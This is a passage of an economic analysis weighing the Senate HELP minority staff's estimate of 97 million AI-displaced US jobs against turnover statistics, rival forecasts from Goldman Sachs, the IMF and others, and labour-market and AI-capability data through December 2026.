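| ITIF | About 6% of workers a year | Gross job losses | Cuts at shrinking and closing workplaces | 33% |

Rinehart multiplied his monthly figure by 120 to get 480–720 million "job separations" over a decade, and concluded that 100 million would be no more than about 20% of normal turnover. His monthly range fits the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025), which gives 5.1 million separations for October 2025, the month he wrote. But 2.9 million of those were quits, and only 1.9 million were layoffs and discharges. The split was similar in July 2026, with 3.1 million quits and 1.7 million layoffs and discharges, according to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

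The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts every employee who leaves the payroll during the month as a separation, including those who retire or transfer. When a waiter quits for a better restaurant and the old one hires a replacement, the Bureau records a separation even though the position still exists, and it records another if the replacement quits. In October 2025, employers hired 5.1 million people, as many as left. Separations therefore show how often people leave jobs but very little about how many positions disappear, so Rinehart's comparison makes the 97 million look smaller than it should.

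Pethokoukis was closer with "nearly 2 million," which matches the count of layoffs and discharges and leaves out quits, but he called them jobs "eliminated." An employer may fill a discharged worker's position the next week. The count also includes suspensions of more than seven days, as defined by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020), and some of those workers return. Gresser's *U.S. layoffs are up for four consecutive years*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, puts the full-year total for 2025 at 21.2 million. The staff's figure works out to 9.7 million a year, so if the AI losses came on top of ordinary layoffs, the total would rise by almost half.

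ITIF chose the best measure of job loss but gave a quarterly rate as an annual one. It wrote that around 6% of US workers lose their jobs "every year due to downsizing or closures," and used this to make the Goldman Sachs estimate of worldwide losses look small. That figure matches gross job losses, which add up the net cuts at every private workplace that shrinks or closes, and so exclude workers who quit and are replaced. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), these losses were between 5.4% and 6.2% of private employment *per quarter* from 2015 to 2025, except in the first half of 2020. ITIF's own researchers, Atkinson and Dascoli (2021), had earlier used the same data in *Even After COVID-19, the U.S. Labor Market Remains More Stable* and correctly reported a 5.8% chance of job loss "in any given quarter."

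Multiplying by four would not give the annual rate either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual Business Employment Dynamics Data* explains that some quarterly losses and gains cancel out over a year. A hotel that cuts fifty jobs in one quarter and restores them in the next has a quarterly loss but no annual one. ITIF's mistake weakened its own argument, because if only 6% of workers lost their jobs in a normal year, the staff's figure of 9.7 million lost jobs a year, or 5.7% of Rinehart's 170 million workers, would nearly double the rate.

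Gross job losses were 7.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Summary* (2026). The staff's estimate of 97 million jobs over ten years averages 2.4 million a quarter, a third of that. So the churn argument does establish that the economy already eliminates far more than 97 million positions in a decade, at least temporarily, without mass unemployment.

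The economy absorbs regular job losses because other workplaces add jobs at almost the same pace. Gains exceeded losses in 37 of the 44 quarters from 2015 through 2025, which supports Pethokoukis's remark that the economy typically creates more jobs than it eliminates. But the margin is thin. In the first quarter of 2026, gains were 7.4 million and the net increase was only 88,000. An extra 2.4 million losses with no extra hiring would have turned that into a net loss of about 2.3 million. Comparing the 97 million with the usual job gains and losses can't show whether the extra hiring would happen, which is what ITIF and the staff were arguing about.

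### The robot tax and the other proposals

Rinehart and ITIF both rejected the staff's robot tax, an excise on AI and automation whose revenue would go to affected workers. Rinehart objected that robots are hard to define and that the staff never said how large a program the tax should fund. He argued that a real crisis would call for better help with job transitions rather than a tax on one class of equipment. ITIF predicted that the tax would slow wage growth and drive manufacturing to China, but it backed some of the staff's other ideas, including better unemployment insurance and paid parental leave. Most of the proposals don't depend on the 97 million figure, because the staff defended them mainly by pointing to decades of weak wages and declining unions. The number matters more for aid to displaced workers. The staff wanted to end tax breaks for automation and put the roughly $1.5 trillion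 raised over ten years toward such aid, which is about $15,000 each for 97 million people but $150,000 each for 10 million. They also proposed making companies report when layoffs are due to automation. That rule would be useful however many jobs are at risk, because it would provide some of the evidence the staff lacked when they turned automatable tasks into lost jobs.

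## How the figure compares with other estimates and with later data

The Senate HELP Committee's minority staff gave their estimate, 97 million, as a number of jobs rather than a share of the workforce. Their table implies that they counted about 1.55 million accountants and auditors. That looks too high to have come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which omits the self-employed, and closer to the Bureau's employment projections, which include them. AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's critique, puts the US workforce at 168 million. With that figure, 97 million is about 58% of American jobs, compared with 57% using Rinehart's rounder workforce figure.

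### What the other forecasters counted

The staff cited Goldman Sachs as forecasting a possible worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation," but Goldman's summary of its 2023 research said only that AI "could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation." The staff's quotation left out "expose the equivalent of," which changes the meaning. Goldman's figure adds up parts of jobs, so four jobs would count as one if AI could do a quarter of each. The bank also said that not all of the automated work would lead to layoffs, because AI could do only part of most jobs and was more likely to help those workers than to replace them.

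Silicon Republic had already made the staff's mistake in a 2023 news story, *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts*. ITIF then argued that the number was small, at less than 10% of the world's jobs over ten years, but it repeated the staff's reading of the number as a job loss, which Goldman had not forecast.

ITIF also misread the productivity forecast in the same research. It described Goldman's forecast as a 1.5% gain over ten years and called that "anemic," but Goldman had forecast that productivity *growth* would be 1.5 percentage points higher over a ten-year period. If that means 1.5 points a year, output per worker would end up about 16% higher.

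Goldman's estimates of American job losses were far lower than the staff's. Its 2023 research estimated that AI could replace 7% of US jobs, according to RTTNews' *Generative AI Could Impact 300 Mln Jobs*. Two months before the staff published, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) put job losses at 6–7% of the US workforce, with a range of 3–14% under other assumptions. The 6–7% figure amounts to 10 to 12 million people, about a ninth of the staff's total.

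Goldman's newest estimate is higher. In October 2026, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs wrote that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). On a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026, Briggs had said that the 9% amounted to 15 million Americans over ten years and that he expected new jobs to absorb them. He estimated that this would require only a 5% increase in job creation from its current pace of about 30 million jobs a year. By the same arithmetic, absorbing 97 million people would require an increase of about a third.

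Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist whose work on automation the staff had cited, said on the same podcast that he expected net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years, and larger losses over ten to fifteen years if companies keep investing mainly in AI that replaces workers.

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and almost 40% worldwide are exposed to AI. The 60% is close to the HELP minority staff's 58% but doesn't support it, because it counts jobs whose required abilities overlap heavily with what AI can do. The researchers then used a second index to judge whether AI would help or replace the people in those jobs, based partly on the work's social, ethical and physical setting. They concluded that AI might harm about half of the exposed jobs,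 or roughly 30% of all jobs in advanced economies, but did not estimate how many would disappear. The Daily Tribune repeated the worldwide figure two years later in *40% of jobs globally are exposed to AI* (2026).

The staff modeled their method on a study by Eloundou and colleagues, which has a similar problem because its headline numbers depend on the share of tasks used as the cutoff. According to Lund and colleagues' summary, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, but only 19% have at least half. The staff quoted a third number from the same research, that 46% of jobs could have more than half of their tasks affected as the technology develops.

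Critics of the staff's estimate relied heavily on Frey and Osborne's older figure of 47%. ITIF wrote that Frey and Osborne had "wrongly predicted the loss of 47 percent of jobs," again treating a risk as a loss, since they had estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation. ITIF also noted that the number of insurance underwriters had grown, which is evidence against the ranking of jobs but little evidence about the total. Rinehart credited the later, much lower estimate of 9% to the consultancy PwC, though economists usually trace it to a 2016 OECD paper by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn. They looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, whereas Frey and Osborne had judged whole occupations.

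| Estimate | What it counts | Technology | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP minority staff, 2025 | Displacement, gross | AI and automated machines | Ten years | 58% of US jobs |
| Frey and Osborne | Jobs at high risk | Computers and robots | No fixed date | 47% of US jobs |
| Later task-based study | Jobs at high risk | Computers and robots | No fixed date | 9% of jobs |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Exposure of at least half of a worker's tasks | Language models and software built on them | No fixed date | 19% of US workers |
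| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Exposure, in full-time equivalents | Generative AI | No fixed date for jobs | 18% of work worldwide, per RTTNews |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024 | Exposure | AI | No fixed date | 60% of jobs in advanced economies |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Displacement, gross | AI | Ten years | Up to 9% of workers |
| Acemoglu, 2026 | Net job loss | AI | Five years | Under 2–4% of jobs |

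### Why 58% is so much higher than 9%

The staff's figure is higher partly because its scope is wider. The staff asked GPT-4.1 about robots and other machines as well as software, and about ten years of future progress. Acemoglu estimated that physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy, and said that a breakthrough in combining AI with robotics would hugely increase the number of jobs at stake. Jobs done largely by hand account for about 15 million of the 32 million losses in the staff's printed rows. If the unprinted occupations had the same mix, removing manual jobs would leave about 52 million losses. That is still 31% of American jobs, more than three times Goldman's newest estimate and more than twice the top of its 2025 range, so including robots can't account for the whole difference.

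Estimates also depend on how much time is allowed for AI to improve and be adopted. In 2025 Goldman's economists estimated that 2.5% of US jobs would be at risk if current uses of AI spread across the whole economy, compared with 6–7% once employers had fully adopted the technology.

The conversion from automatable work to lost jobs seems to matter more than scope. According to Fortune (2026), Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours in the US, but that only 6–7% of jobs would go. They assumed that AI would raise productivity by 15%, then applied the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses. If the staff's rule was proportional, so that 58% of jobs lost means 58% of work automated, the gap between the two forecasts splits into two parts:

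58 ÷ 6.5 = (58 ÷ 25) × (25 ÷ 6.5), or about 8.9 = 2.3 × 3.8

The staff expected machines to take over 2.3 times as much work as Goldman did, because of robots, future progress and GPT-4.1's judgment. The remaining factor of 3.8 comes from how the staff converted automated work into lost jobs. If they had used Goldman's ratio of jobs lost to work automated, their estimate would have been about 25 million instead of 97 million. The split between the two factors depends on an assumption about the staff's rule, which they did not disclose.

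Goldman's conversion of productivity gains into job displacement is also uncertain. Its economists assumed the same 15% productivity gain in 2025 and 2026, yet their estimate of displacement rose from 6–7% to 9%. The increase must therefore have come mostly from a change in the assumed link between productivity and jobs, rather than a higher estimate of what AI can do. Goldman also based that link on past technologies, which may be a poor guide to AI.

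Neil Thompson, another MIT researcher on the Goldman podcast, rejected the intuition behind a proportional rule, that automating 30% of a job cuts demand for its workers by 30%. He thinks the outcome depends on which tasks machines take over. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job. Wages fell, but the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers automated the easy part of proofreading, which left fewer, better-paid people to do the rest. The taxi example is a problem for both sides, because automation hurt drivers by lowering their pay, which a count of lost jobs would miss.

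### What has happened to jobs so far

Spread evenly over ten years, 97 million lost jobs would be about 808,000 a month. No losses on that scale had shown up by December 2026. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) put AI's net effect at about 16,000 fewer jobs a month over the year to April. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that by June the bank's estimate was about 11,000. It also reported that the bank had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month.

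These figures are not directly comparable with the staff's. Goldman's monthly estimates subtract the jobs that AI helps to create, while the 97 million is a gross figure. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and positions that employers let lapse when someone quits, but it includes cuts that companies blame on AI and would have made anyway. Scherer thinks that many, if not most, announced AI layoffs are of this kind. Company statements are also erratic, with employers citing AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. But even if the true number of AI layoffs were ten times Goldman's count, it would be about 50,000 a month.

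Goldman's economists have nonetheless become more confident that AI is affecting employment. In August 2025 they found no significant correlation between AI exposure and job growth or unemployment. By December 2026 they reported a statistically significant link between higher AI adoption and weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing. Dong wrote that the effect had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). She saw it mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Meanwhile, data center construction had pushed employment in related building trades 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

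Researchers disagree most about young workers. In the Stanford study that Sanders cited in 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and found a 16% decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that AI is probably not the main cause of such declines. They matched unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 through October 2025 to occupations in each state. People in highly exposed occupations had usually been 20–80% less likely to file a claim than people in the least exposed ones. That gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and disappeared in some later quarters.

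Frank and colleagues found that the change tracked interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in 2022. Exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but the effect was no longer significant once their statistical model included interest rates. Unemployment claims miss most new graduates, so the team also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT.

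This is good evidence against blaming AI for the whole slump in entry-level hiring, but AI may still have caused part of it. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk in computing jobs rose after ChatGPT's release. The claims data also end in the month the staff published their report, so they don't cover 2026, when the models were much more capable.

Two other studies found losses in exposed jobs. As Lund and colleagues describe it, Dominski and Lee (2025) used a federal household survey to compare late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. A 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with a 5.6 to 8.5 percentage point decline in employment. Their comparison starts after the deterioration that Frank's team found had begun, so interest rates may explain some of the result. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim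 and colleagues, 2026), another IMF staff paper, compared employment across US regions in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and that AI is unlikely to assist. Five years after demand for AI skills appeared, employment in those occupations was 3.6% lower in regions with greater demand for such skills than in other regions. This is far below the 64% loss that the HELP minority staff projected for accountants.

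Evidence from Denmark suggests that heavy use of chatbots does not necessarily hurt workers, at least at first. Frank and colleagues summarize a second round of research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found no measurable effect on earnings even though nearly everyone used chatbots at workplaces that supported them.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar view of the US in July 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. Overall unemployment was 4.2% in June, and he did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. McCrory was contradicting his own chief executive, Dario Amodei, although an AI company has an interest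 in calming fears about jobs. Amodei had softened his warnings in May, but reports that he had withdrawn them were premature, because in June he argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology."

### What AI can do, and what may follow

In July 2026 Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, with which Frank and two of his coauthors are affiliated, published a four-sentence open letter on AI's economic impact. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They wrote that AI might become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could cause "large-scale job displacement." They gave no number, so they did not endorse the 97 million, but they did treat mass displacement within the staff's time frame as a serious possibility.

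Some critics had dismissed that possibility because they thought AI could not do the work. ITIF wrote that language models are "just software" and are limited in what they can do. Scherer argued that errors are built into the models and that linking models into agents often makes those errors worse.

The Remote Labor Index tests such claims directly. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. In October 2025, when the index and the staff's report both came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its newest model had reached 41.3%. This sixteenfold improvement in thirteen months suggests that errors are easier to reduce than Scherer supposed.

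Scherer's economic argument has held up better. He wrote that companies can't cut many jobs until AI makes workers more productive, and that there was no measurable sign of such a gain in the economy as a whole. In December 2026, Wilkins was still calling the evidence of workplace productivity gains scarce. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, so it provides no evidence about robots, on which almost half of the losses in the staff's printed rows depend.

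Slow adoption could explain why AI has improved so much faster than employment has changed. Lichtenberg reports that only 25% of US workplaces were using AI by late 2026. Briggs also found that companies have historically put off much of their automation until recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman believes the layoffs are delayed.

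Fourteen months with little effect therefore do not refute a ten-year forecast, but they do rule out a steady path to 97 million lost jobs, which would have eliminated about 11 million by December 2026. To reach 97 million by October 2035, losses would now have to average more than 900,000 a month. If Briggs is right about the timing, the next recession will test the forecast much better than the past year has.
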